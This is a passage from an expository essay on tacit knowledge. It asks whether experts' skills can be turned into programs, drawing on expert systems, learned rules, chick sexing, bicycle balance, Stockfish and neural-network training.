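In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Lenat died in 2023 without achieving the breakthrough he had predicted, and Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. The company's secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check.

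Anyone can say that half a table is not a table, and Cyc's staff entered an average of about 15,000 items per person-year, so difficulty in stating such facts does not explain why Cyc failed. It may have failed because the list of facts has no end, or because logic is a poor way of using them. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram favours the second explanation. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for more than logic. Or the missing part may have been knowledge that nobody can put into sentences, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since before Cyc began.

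### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that rules are for beginners. A learner driver follows instructions such as changing gear at a certain speed, starts to take the situation into account with practice, and eventually changes gear at the right moment without consulting any rule. On this view, experts have experienced so many situations that they see at once what to do. If an interviewer insists on rules, they fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, and a program built from those rules will perform like a competent beginner.

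Dreyfus also thought that writing more rules would not help. Any rule has exceptions, and someone has to judge whether the present case is one of them. If that judgement needs another rule, that rule will have exceptions too. He said people avoid this regress because they have bodies and grow up among other people, which lets them tell what matters in a situation without working it out.

Programmers still built useful expert systems, which is good evidence that rules can do skilled work. The judges accepted MYCIN's plans more than twice as often as the medical student's. But MYCIN's success doesn't show that doctors think in rules, because a doctor may recognise tuberculosis at a glance while a program reaches the same diagnosis by adding up certainty factors.

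The Dreyfus brothers responded to the example of XCON by pointing out that even experienced technical editors had to work through an order step by step, so it was no surprise that rules could match them. This is plausible, but it narrows their claim a good deal. If some experts work by rules, whether a program can be built from what experts say depends on the job, and someone has to find out by trying.

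McDermott's interviews partly support both sides. His experts could not list everything they knew, but they could recognise a bad layout when they saw one, much as Dreyfus would expect. Yet they could usually then say what was wrong with it, and the rules based on those conversations worked on new orders.

### Why expert systems declined

Companies lost much of their enthusiasm for expert systems in the late 1980s. Some of the reasons had little to do with knowledge, such as the collapse of the market for the specialised computers that many of the programs ran on. Nobody seems to have measured how much each reason contributed to the decline across the industry, so the best evidence comes from individual systems.

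At Digital, maintaining XCON was a much bigger problem than experts' inability to explain themselves. XCON still worked when the company decided to rewrite it, but its thousands of rules were expensive to maintain because the products they described kept changing. Cyc's staff could state common knowledge, but 30 million entries did not produce the understanding Lenat had hoped for. In both cases, people's inability to say what they knew explains at most part of the trouble.

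These cases probably understate how much that inability mattered, because programmers chose jobs that suited rules. McDermott thought he had been lucky even in his choice of computer. Digital had a bigger problem with an older line, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many parts and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. He believed that Digital would never have adopted XCON if he had started with the PDP-11. A project that stopped after a few fruitless interviews would have left no rule counts or accuracy figures. Jobs that depend on seeing or hearing seldom reached the interview stage, unless a person made the observations and typed them in, as MYCIN's users did.

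## Are the rules people state worse than rules learned from their decisions?

Expert systems failed for many reasons, so their record gives only a rough idea of how much people leave out of the rules they state. In a more direct test, people make a set of decisions and also write down rules for making them. A computer then learns rules from some of the decisions, and the researcher checks whether the learned rules or the written ones better predict the rest.

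Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, ran this test with business students, who were used to rating their lecturers. Each student graded about 95 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, based only on four marks, also on five-point scales, for teaching important concepts, teaching method, raising students' interest and attitude towards students. The students then wrote if-then rules to reproduce their grades. Most finished the grading in less than twenty minutes but needed more than an hour to write the rules. Of the 39 students who did the grading, only 14 completed a set of rules to their own satisfaction.

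The researchers trained several learning methods on 70% of each student's grades and kept the other 30% for testing. They squared the error of each prediction, so an error of one point counted as 1 and an error of two points counted as 4. The average was 1.269 for the students' rules, 0.533 for linear regression, which finds the best weight for each of the four marks, and 0.319 for neural networks, which are learned formulas that can also fit more complicated patterns. (The results listed for each student give slightly higher averages of 1.36, 0.57 and 0.34. The published averages appear to come from dividing by 15 instead of 14.) For all 14 students, the network's predictions were better than those of the student's own rules.

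The rules did surprisingly badly. Judging by how much the grades varied, guessing the average grade for every lecturer would have given an error of about 1. Gaps in the rules may partly explain their poor performance. The students wrote about 13 rules each, but four marks with five levels each can combine in 625 ways, and Ben-David and Mandel don't explain how they scored a lecturer whom no rule covered. The rules also put a lecturer with better marks below one with worse marks more often than the grades did.

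The if-then format probably made the students' stated rules worse. Regression did about as well as the network for most students, and its average error is higher mainly because it failed badly on one of them. Four weights were therefore enough to describe most of what a student was doing, and anyone could write down four weights. Morris and colleagues later found that people choosing between homes can report their weights fairly accurately, so the students might have done much better if someone had asked them for weights.

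Ben-David and Mandel also point out that the students weren't experienced decision-makers, that they may not have tried very hard because the lecturers were imaginary, and that the researchers accepted the first version of every rule.

### Soybean diseases

In the best-known comparison, Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois produced two sets of rules for a program to diagnose soybean diseases for farmers. The researchers wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. A computer produced the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed, by looking for combinations of symptoms that separated each disease from the rest. The group then tested both sets on 340 new cases.

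People who cite Michalski and Chilausky's 1980 comparison often say that the pathologists' rules were right 71.8% of the time and the learned rules 97.6%. In *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, Michalski, Davis and colleagues confirm both numbers and explain that the figures count only the program's first choice. The program could also list alternatives. The list included the right disease in 96.9% of cases with the pathologists' rules and in 100% with the learned rules, and it averaged fewer than three diseases with either set. The pathologists' rules therefore nearly always narrowed the diagnosis to a few diseases that included the right one, but they were much worse than the learned rules at putting it first.

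The order of the list depended on some arithmetic that the pathologists had not supplied. Their rule for powdery mildew, for example, has three significant signs (the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on the upper side of the leaf) and two confirming signs (dry weather and a normal or high temperature). The program averaged the signs within each group and then gave the significant group 80% of the weight. A plant with all three significant signs and one of the two confirming signs scores

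0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew, so the program lists that disease as a serious alternative. The plant meets every significant condition for downy mildew except one, which is that the mildew grows on the *lower* side of the leaf. A pathologist might well have treated that condition as decisive, but the formula counted it as one of seven.

Michalski and colleagues tried several ways of combining the conditions and kept the one that worked best for each set of rules, but they assumed the 80–20 split. The researchers' formula, rather than anything the pathologists left out, may therefore have caused some of the wrong first choices. MYCIN's designers had also invented the formula for combining their specialists' rules, with better results.

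Learning the rules required experts too. Pathologists had diagnosed the cases the computer learned from, and Ben-David and Mandel object that the learning program also contained knowledge from experts. Someone also had to decide which symptoms to record. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, says that only a specialist can do this, and that specialists do it easily even if they can't state whole rules. They tend to include a few unnecessary symptoms, but the computer can ignore those.

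Some of the pathologists' rules may also have contained plain mistakes. Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried to check the experiment about ten years later, and *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) reproduces her notes. The pathologists' rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in her copy of the data came from places with above-normal rainfall. Someone may have written "less than" instead of "greater than". For a leaf disease, the pathologists' rule and the learned rule disagreed about rainfall, and she couldn't tell whether the rule or the data was wrong.

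Edwards also tried to reproduce some of the published results for the pathologists' rules by hand and could not. But her copy of the data probably differed from the original, which weakens this evidence. It included 144 plants that had fallen over but were recorded as having normal stems. The learned rules were probably better than the pathologists' rules, but the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

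### First drafts and revised rules

Michie gives different figures for the soybean work, taken from a 1976 report. He says the rules of the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen got 83% of 376 test cases right, while the learned rules got more than 99%. The published comparison left out four of the nineteen diseases, which explains the different number of cases and may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

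Michie reports that when Jacobsen saw the results, he worked hard on his rules with the computer's help and raised their accuracy to 93%, which closed more than half of the gap. The experts at Digital had likewise remembered more rules when McDermott showed them XCON's mistakes. A test of first drafts, such as the students' rules for grading lecturers, therefore exaggerates how much people can't put into words.

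Revision can take years, though. *Combining Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Methods to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule-Bases* (Mahoney, 1996) describes five people at the US tax authority who wrote the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit. Each of them could easily decide whether a return needed an audit, and they seldom disagreed. Writing the rules took them just over two years. The finished rules made the right decision over 90% of the time, but the team admitted that these still weren't perfect.

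Even imperfect rules contain useful information. Mahoney reviews several programs that start with an expert's rules and use examples to correct them. On tasks such as finding the places in DNA where a gene begins to be active, these programs were more accurate than programs that learned from examples alone, especially when there were few examples. An expert who gets a rule slightly wrong may still know which facts belong together, and a program needs many examples to learn this from examples alone.

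Jacobsen eventually gave up his own rules and used the ones the computer had learned for reference. He could do this because the learned rules were in the same if-then form as his. Under one of them, a plant has purple seed stain if its leaves are normal and its seeds are abnormal but of normal size. Anyone can understand this rule, and a farmer could apply it without a computer.

Rules of this kind can also be very short. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) had a computer learn rules for predicting whether breast cancer would return within five years. The rules contained 41 combinations of conditions and were right 66% of the time. When the researchers kept only the two most typical combinations, accuracy rose slightly, to 68%, compared with 64% for five specialists. These scores are modest for a question with two possible answers,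 and the researchers compared the rules with the specialists' predictions, not with rules the specialists had stated.

So learning from people's decisions can make tacit knowledge explicit, provided that people can read the result. The students' neural networks predicted the grades well, but they consisted of numbers that no student could have used as rules.

### Advice for tutors

A language model can read what experts did and describe it in ordinary sentences. Cho, Funk and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, 2026) tested whether such a description is more useful than what the experts say about themselves. They used real conversations from maths lessons in which a child makes a mistake, along with the tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

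Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: work out what kind of error the child made, choose a strategy, and identify its purpose. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to infer how the experts think. Its guide had about eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

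The researchers then tested the guides on 122 other conversations. In one experiment, GPT-4o replied to the children's mistakes. In the other, 456 people who had never tutored maths did, each with one of the guides or none. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

GPT-4o scored 0.246 points higher with the guide from the conversations than with the guide from the interviews, and novices scored 0.517 points higher. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview guide reduced this gap to 0.43, and the conversation guide removed it.

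Cho and colleagues think this confirms Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. But most of the improvement was in tone. Novices with the conversation guide scored 0.818 points higher for caring than novices with the interview guide, and there was no reliable difference in usefulness. Encouragement is the first step in the conversation guide, but in the interview guide it is only one item in a long list of possible strategies, where a novice could easily overlook it. Experts can say "praise the child for trying", so the interview guide's weakness here is poor evidence that their knowledge was tacit.

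When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe how expert maths teachers think, without showing it any conversations or other examples, the guide it wrote also did about as well as the interview guide in both experiments. GPT-4o presumably learned this advice from text that people had written. Ordinary teaching tips from two American colleges did about as well overall as the conversation guide when GPT-4o wrote the replies, although the conversation guide led to more useful replies.

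When Cho and colleagues made GPT-4o fit what it had learned from the conversations into three steps, its guide was no longer significantly better than the interview guide in either experiment. Some of the earlier advantage may have come from giving people eight concrete instructions instead of three general ones with menus attached.

GPT-4o's scoring is another reason for caution. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (correlation 0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). The main results held when a model from another company did the scoring. But GPT-4o scored its own replies, written with the conversation guide, 0.675 points higher than the experts' replies. If the aim is to find out what experts know, a scale that rates imitations above the experts' own replies must also be measuring something else, such as how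 consistently replies begin with praise.

The result also depends on the model. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the interview guide led to better replies than any guide the model wrote.

### Chess positions

In chess, researchers can judge a rule by how many games a program wins with it, without having to ask whether the rule agrees with an expert. Stockfish, a free chess program, looks ahead through many sequences of moves and scores each position it reaches. Before August 2020, it calculated the score from hand-written formulas for chess concepts such as king safety. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, these formulas were "handcrafted by experts" and then tested and tuned in games.

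In that month the developers added a small neural network that could calculate the score instead. It had learned from millions of positions, each scored by looking some moves ahead. The program could use either method with the same search, which made them easy to compare. In the developers' tests, the network made Stockfish more than 80 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player with an 80-point lead is expected to score about 61%, counting a draw as half a win.

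Other sources give larger figures. Doggers' *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a 130-point gain between two releases, but that includes the effect of other changes to the program. *SF wiki exploration*, a Lichess forum post, quotes the project's documentation as saying that the hand-written method was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network when the developers removed it in 2023. With that gap, the network would score about 81% of the available points in games between the two. But the developers had stopped working on the hand-written formulas in 2020 and had kept improving the network, so the 80-point figure is the fairer comparison.

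The developers had kept the old formulas in case their ideas could improve the network or the search. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, they never did. The formulas were probably the best of their kind and made up about a quarter of the program, but they no longer added much to its strength.

The comparison doesn't measure how much grandmasters leave out when they explain their moves, because nobody wrote the formulas by copying down a grandmaster's thoughts, and the network didn't learn from grandmasters' decisions. Stockfish's programmers could try any idea, keep it if it won more games, and adjust its numbers automatically. This makes the network's result more impressive in one way, since the hand-written formulas had every advantage except being trained as a whole. But Stockfish could already beat any human player with those formulas, and the developers replaced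 them because the network was even stronger.

### Day-old chicks

In other cases, experts can't explain a skill but somebody else can. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as they hatch, which requires looking closely at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's rear opening. Professional chick sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

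Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and watched him work. Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, had looked at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks on and off for almost twenty years but couldn't tell the males from the females. He and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the important part of each picture. They noticed that the circled parts were rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

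The researchers put the rule on a single sheet. They explained where to find the bump, and wrote that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. They tested 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Before reading the sheet, one group sorted 60.5% of the 18 pictures correctly, which is not much better than guessing. After reading it for about a minute, they got 84% right. The people who took the test twice without seeing the sheet did not improve.

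Five professionals scored only 72% on the same pictures. The novices also started to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the pictures the two groups found difficult rose from 0.21 before the novices read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the sheet described much of what the professionals were looking at.

The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and professionals are used to live chicks, which they can squeeze gently to make the shape clearer. In one photograph, the angle made a hollow bump look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong. The sheet also didn't teach anyone how to hold a chick and open its vent without hurting it. Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used for the test, so they did not show how well it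 would work on other pictures.

The result is still striking because the job normally takes so long to learn. The professionals said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their best. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked their work, and none could remember seeing a simple diagram like the ones on the sheet. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they already had part of the rule in words, but nobody had worked out for them exactly where a beginner should look and what to compare.

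This weakens one step in the argument about programming, that if experts can't say how they do something, nobody can. A psychologist who had never sexed a chick wrote a useful rule after watching an expert and asking him to circle some pictures, much as the computer in Illinois found rules that Jacobsen had not stated. The psychologist's rule probably doesn't cover every case. Biederman and Shiffrar think professionals also memorise many rare types in which the difference in shape is hard to see, and one of the sexers had heard that there were more than a thousand types for each sex.

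The sheet was also written for people, who can already pick out a small round bump in a photograph. A programmer in 1987 would still have had to explain that step to a computer.

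## Would a complete description of a person's thinking be enough to write the program?

Suppose a chick sexer could explain every step of her thinking, including how she tells a male's round bump from a flat one. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a description like that would always be enough to design a machine that does the same thing.

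He relied on a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about simplified nerve cells. Some of a cell's inputs excite it and others inhibit it. The cell fires a moment after enough of its exciting inputs are active at once, unless an inhibiting input is also active. Some cells need one exciting input to fire and others need two.

A single cell can carry out a small rule. For "go if the light is green and the road is clear", you connect "green light" and "clear road" to a cell that needs two exciting inputs. To add "unless an ambulance is coming", you connect "ambulance coming" as an inhibiting input. Cells can send their output to other cells, so a large network can carry out a long list of rules.

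McCulloch and Pitts showed that some finite network can do anything that a person can define strictly in a finite number of words. A rule for multiplying covers numbers of any length, but a finite network, like any real computer, has room only for numbers up to some size. Von Neumann concluded that a machine can do whatever people can "completely and unambiguously put into words". He thought this ended a familiar kind of argument, in which someone describes a mental ability exactly and then claims that no mechanism could have it. The reverse is also true, because anyone can describe a network in words by listing its cells and connections.

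So the first step of the argument about programming is true in principle. Von Neumann left open whether the network would fit inside a real brain, and whether people could describe every kind of behaviour completely and unambiguously.

### How long the description would be

His example was recognising a triangle. A triangle with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines, or are only patches of shading. Someone could describe each of these too, but the list would keep growing, and it would be hard to say exactly which shapes count as triangles.

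Recognizing triangles is also only a tiny part of the general ability to see that two things look alike, which von Neumann called visual analogy. He said nobody could tell whether describing that ability would take thousands of books or millions. He thought the simplest description might be a list of the connections in the visual part of the brain.

Mathematicians now discuss this idea in terms of description length, the length of the shortest text from which someone could reproduce a thing exactly. For one of the business students who graded lecturers on four marks, a complete table of grades would have 625 rows, one for each combination of marks. If the student added up weighted marks to get each grade, four weights and a starting value would produce the whole table. If the student picked the grades at random, probably no description would be much shorter than the table.

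A description can be complete without explaining much. Take a small program that recognises handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs. Each of 128 units in the middle multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a weight of its own, adds up the results and one extra number, and passes on the total if it is positive. Ten output units, one for each digit, do a similar sum with the 128 totals, and the digit with the highest score wins. The number of parameters is

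(784 + 1) × 128 + (128 + 1) × 10 = 101,770

The program's numbers, printed at 500 to a page, would fill a book of about 200 pages. Together with the instructions for the sums, the book would describe the program completely, and you could use it to do the calculation by hand. One picture takes about 100,000 multiplications, so at ten seconds each, working out that a picture shows a 7 would take about seven weeks of full-time work. After following every step, you probably still couldn't say which features the program uses to recognize a 7.

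There might be a description much shorter than a list of the brain's visual connections. No general method can find the shortest description, so failing to find a short rule after a long search doesn't prove that none exists. Von Neumann's suggestion about the brain was therefore a guess, and he presented it as one. It is clearly wrong for narrow tasks such as reading digits, which can be described in a 200-page book, far shorter than a list of those connections.

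If he was right about seeing in general, perfect introspection would not have helped programmers much, because the full description would have been too long. Cheng puts the number of connections in a human brain at 100 trillion. Someone who could sense every connection and report one a second would need about three million years to report them all.

### Rules that depend on seeing

A short description can also fail because it includes a step the computer can't carry out. A nurse might follow the rule "If the wound looks infected, call the surgeon." A programmer can't use this rule unless the computer can already recognize an infected wound. Recognizing infection is not a *primitive*, which is the programmer's word for an operation that a machine can carry out without further instructions, such as adding two numbers or checking which is larger.

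The programmer could ask the nurse what she means. She might say that the skin is red well beyond the stitches, that it feels warm, and that it is worse than yesterday. Even if this is an accurate and complete account of her reasons, the programmer still has to define "red", "warm" and "worse".

"Red" is hard to program, because the amount of red light a camera records at each pixel depends on the lamp, the shadows and the patient's skin as well as on the wound. People see a colour as much the same in different lighting, an ability called colour constancy. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that image-recognition programs lacked it. One such program mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks thinks no person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

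The nurse can't help with this, because she sees that the skin is red and can't report any earlier steps. Her explanation starts with what she has already seen, but the program has to start with the numbers from the camera. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because "red" is not an unambiguous instruction for a machine that has only those numbers. A person could therefore report all of their reasons truthfully and still not give a programmer what the theorem requires.

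Written procedures for doctors have the same gap. The physician Stephen Henry pointed out in the Polanyi Society's journal in 2011 that a step-by-step procedure for diagnosing a rash is useful only to someone who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn. He doubted that a machine could reliably spot a rash that kept changing shape and moving around the body, or one on sunburnt skin. A person would probably have to tell the machine when the rash was there.

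Researchers have since used training to supply this kind of primitive. In *Scalable and objective wound infection screening from clinical images using deep learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 photographs of wounds to develop a system that detects infection. A team at the Mayo Clinic trained another on more than 20,000 images from over 6,000 patients, to check photographs that people send in after surgery. These systems look for infected wounds, so they don't settle Henry's harder case of the wandering rash. But they can learn to recognize an infection from photographs without anyone describing what one looks like.

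Polanyi had noticed that people do something similar when they teach each other words. To define a word for something in the world, you eventually have to point at examples, and the learner has to work out what you mean by them. Photographs sorted into infected and uninfected give a computer such examples. Once a system has learned the difference, a programmer can use the nurse's original rule almost word for word. Whether a description is good enough to be a program therefore depends partly on what the machine can already do.

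Even between experts, a description can have gaps that nobody notices. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton recounts how Harry Collins visited British laboratories in the 1970s that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Every scientist who succeeded had learned something from personal contact, not just from written sources. For example, one wire had to be short because of its electrical effect. Early builders copied it from existing lasers without necessarily knowing that its length mattered.

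Anyone who had known this could have written "keep this wire short". Apparently nobody knew it, so Thornton doubts that it was tacit *knowledge* at all. Such a gap, like the rules that Digital's experts forgot to tell McDermott, may show up only when someone tries to build the thing.

### Variables that depend on one another

Cheng argues that some skills are "impossible in principle to write down", however many rules someone adds. His example is Cook Ding, a master butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the thickness and wear of the blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle, the force applied and the individual ox. The best value of each depends on all the others, and they change continuously as the knife moves.

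He has a good case against one format. If a programmer divided each of those seven conditions into ten levels, a full set of if-then rules would need ten million entries, and it would still jump from one level to the next. But people can also write equations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best wrist angle *w* depends on the force *f*, and the best force depends on the angle:

*w* = 6 + 0.5*f*

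*f* = 4 + 0.4*w*

You can't work out either one first, but a computer can start by guessing that *f* is 0, which makes *w* 6. That makes *f* 6.4, which makes *w* 9.2, and after a few more rounds the numbers settle at *w* = 10 and *f* = 8. A real skill would need more variables and more complicated equations, but the variables' dependence on one another wouldn't stop anyone from writing those equations. Astronomers use computers to predict where the planets will be, even though each planet's gravity affects the paths of all the others.

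Cheng would reply that equations are made of separate symbols too. He compares describing a continuous process to copying an oil painting in mosaic. Smaller tiles make a better copy, but it never becomes the painting. That is true, but a program only has to be accurate enough for the job. Physical processes aren't perfectly precise either. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine that represents numbers by electric currents always adds some random error. A digital machine has to round its numbers, but increasing its precision from ten decimal places to eleven makes it only about 10% bigger.

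Nerves also turn continuous quantities into separate pulses. In one of von Neumann's examples, a nerve sends 125 identical pulses a second when the pressure is high and 71 when it is lower.

Small errors sometimes grow, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, even with good equations. But a butcher doesn't have to plan every movement before he starts. He can correct his hand when he feels the knife meet resistance, and a robot with the right sensors could make corrections too.

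Language models are the clearest counterexample, although Cheng uses them as support. He describes them as continuously coupled systems, but they run on digital computers, and each one is a finite list of numbers with a program for using them. Someone could print the whole thing, as with the digit recogniser. Elsewhere, Cheng himself grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the butcher's skill and says that this is impossible only in practice, which brings back the problem of length. (He also has a separate argument based on the failure of expert systems.)

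In practice, though, nobody has written down the butcher's equations, and he can't supply them by examining his own thinking. Someone would have to find them another way.

### How a bicycle stays up

People have found such equations for bicycles. Polanyi gave a formula for the curve a tipping rider should steer. Collins remarked that no person could ride by using it, but a robot with faster reactions might, so this part of cycling was "not quite so tacit after all".

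Thornton objects that a robot's success doesn't change what a human rider knows. A cyclist who can't say how she balances knows no more about it after an engineer builds a machine that can balance. This seems right, so the fact that engineers can program a task doesn't show that people can say how they do it.

The formula isn't a complete program for riding, though. At 4 metres a second, with a lean of about six degrees, it gives a curve with a radius of about 16 metres. On that curve the bicycle stops falling but stays tilted, and to come upright it has to turn more sharply. A simple balancing program measures the lean and how fast it is changing, and many times a second it sets

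steering angle = *k*₁ × lean + *k*₂ × rate of lean

Without interviewing any cyclists, engineers can use the bicycle's speed, shape and weight to work out which values of *k*₁ and *k*₂ will make the lean die away.

An ordinary bicycle does some of this steering by itself. Physics Today's *Bicycle stability in no hands riding* explains that the front wheel touches the ground roughly 5 cm behind the point where the steering axis would meet the ground, so when the bicycle leans, the force from the ground turns the wheel towards the lean. The spinning front wheel also tends to turn that way, as a leaning gyroscope does.

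For a long time, people thought that one or both of these effects explained why a riderless bicycle can stay up. A 2011 analysis, reported by R&D World, found this explanation at least partly wrong. The researchers used a mathematical model to design a bicycle that stays up without relying on either effect at speeds above about 5 mph. Children had been learning to ride since the nineteenth century while scientists were still trying to explain how a riderless bicycle balances.

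None of this shows what a human rider does, which Doyle (1987) set out to measure in *The Skill of Bicycle Riding*. A normal bicycle partly steers itself, so he couldn't tell which handlebar movements came from the rider. He therefore built a bicycle without the self-steering effects, fitted it with instruments that recorded its lean and steering, and blindfolded the riders so that they had fewer senses to rely on.

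The recordings showed that the movement of the handlebars mostly followed the rate at which the bicycle was tipping, after a short delay. The riders also gave occasional quick pushes that controlled how far it leaned. When Doyle programmed a simulated rider to follow the same rule, its movements were almost identical to those of the real riders. He had described a human skill well enough to run it on a computer without any rider telling him the rule.

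His evidence was strongest for riding slowly in a straight line. He ran out of time for more recordings, so his account of turning at normal speeds relied on one successful test run, some general observations and the simulation.

In *Tacit knowledge*, Gourlay (2005) uses these findings to argue that Polanyi was completely wrong about how cyclists keep their balance. The marks of wet tyres on a dry road show that, in a fast turn, the front wheel first turns briefly away from the turn, though most riders believe they begin by steering in the direction they want to go. This is good evidence that riders are wrong about what they do, but weaker evidence against Polanyi's formula, which is about catching a fall, not starting a turn. The recordings are better evidence against the formula, because they show riders responding mainly to how fast they are tipping, while the formula uses only how far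 they have tipped.

Physics worked well here partly because a bicycle is simple. The 2011 model needs only 25 numbers to describe the bicycle's shape and weight distribution, while the digit recogniser uses more than 100,000. Nobody has found similar equations for recognising a friend.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks programmers should stop looking for such descriptions of the mind. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because the world they deal with is. He says programmers should write general methods that can discover this complexity, namely search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, instead of building in what people know about space, objects or symmetry.

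Sutton's evidence is the history of AI. Many chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton says researchers kept trying to make programs work the way they thought their own minds worked. This helped at first but eventually held them back, because computers kept getting faster and general methods made better use of the extra power.

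The history supports Sutton's advice better than his claim about the complexity of minds. A chess program that wins by searching hasn't captured the contents of anyone's mind, so its success isn't evidence of how complex those contents are. But if his advice is right, programmers might have been better off not using a complete description of a person's thinking, even if they had one.

In a reply published about a week later, Brooks objected that learned systems still contain a lot of human knowledge, which people put in when they design the network and label the examples. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without people. Later events weakened some of his other objections. For example, he thought that the rising cost of computing made Sutton's approach impractical, but companies went on to train far larger systems.

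Brooks's best example is the convolutional network, which is widely used to recognise images. In the small digit recogniser, every middle unit has a separate weight for each pixel, so learning to spot a 7 on the left of the picture doesn't necessarily help with a 7 on the right. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, perhaps 25 for a patch of five by five pixels, all over the picture. Its designers have built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He says that learning this from examples would take vastly more computing.

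Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use convolution, so the two men disagree mainly about how much to build in. Convolution builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Anyone can state that fact, and the designers didn't need to know how they themselves see in order to use it. The network still has to learn from examples what a 7 looks like.

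## How does training produce a skill that nobody can state?

The designers of a network that learns to read digits supply a formula with adjustable parameters, a large set of pictures that people have already labelled, a measure of success, and a procedure for adjusting the parameters. They never describe what a 7 looks like. The measure of success is usually a loss, a number that measures how far the program's outputs are from the right ones. A robot or a game-playing program needs an environment to practise in, rather than labelled pictures. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, contrast this approach, in which people design only the rules for changing the connections in a network, with the older one, in which people designed the rules of inference by hand.

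The choice of formula matters a great deal. Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016) gives the example of a puzzle that a group of colleagues disagreed about:

1 + 4 = 5

2 + 5 = 12

3 + 6 = 21

8 + 11 = ?

Multiplying the first number by one more than the second gives 5, 12 and 21, then 96. Adding each line's numbers to the previous answer also gives 5, 12 and 21, but then 40. The article offers a third rule, which multiplies the two numbers, adds one fifth of the sum of 3 and the previous answer, and rounds the result. This also gives 5, 12 and 21, but then 93.

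A program that can't access the previous line will never learn the second or third rule. Designers rule out most patterns before training starts when they choose a program's inputs and the kind of formula it uses. They can't avoid this. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that a learning method that does well on some patterns must do badly on others.

### One step of training

The smallest useful example has two inputs and two weights. The program multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose that the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the right output is 2. The program's output is

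0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0

which is too low by 1. If the loss is half the squared error, it comes to 0.5.

The computer then calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.01 and lower the loss by about 0.01. Raising the second weight by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.02, because its input is 2, and lower the loss by about 0.02. The loss therefore has a slope of −1 for the first weight and −2 for the second, and together these slopes make up the gradient. In this program, each slope is the error (the output minus the target) times the input.

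Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

0.2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3

0.4 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.6

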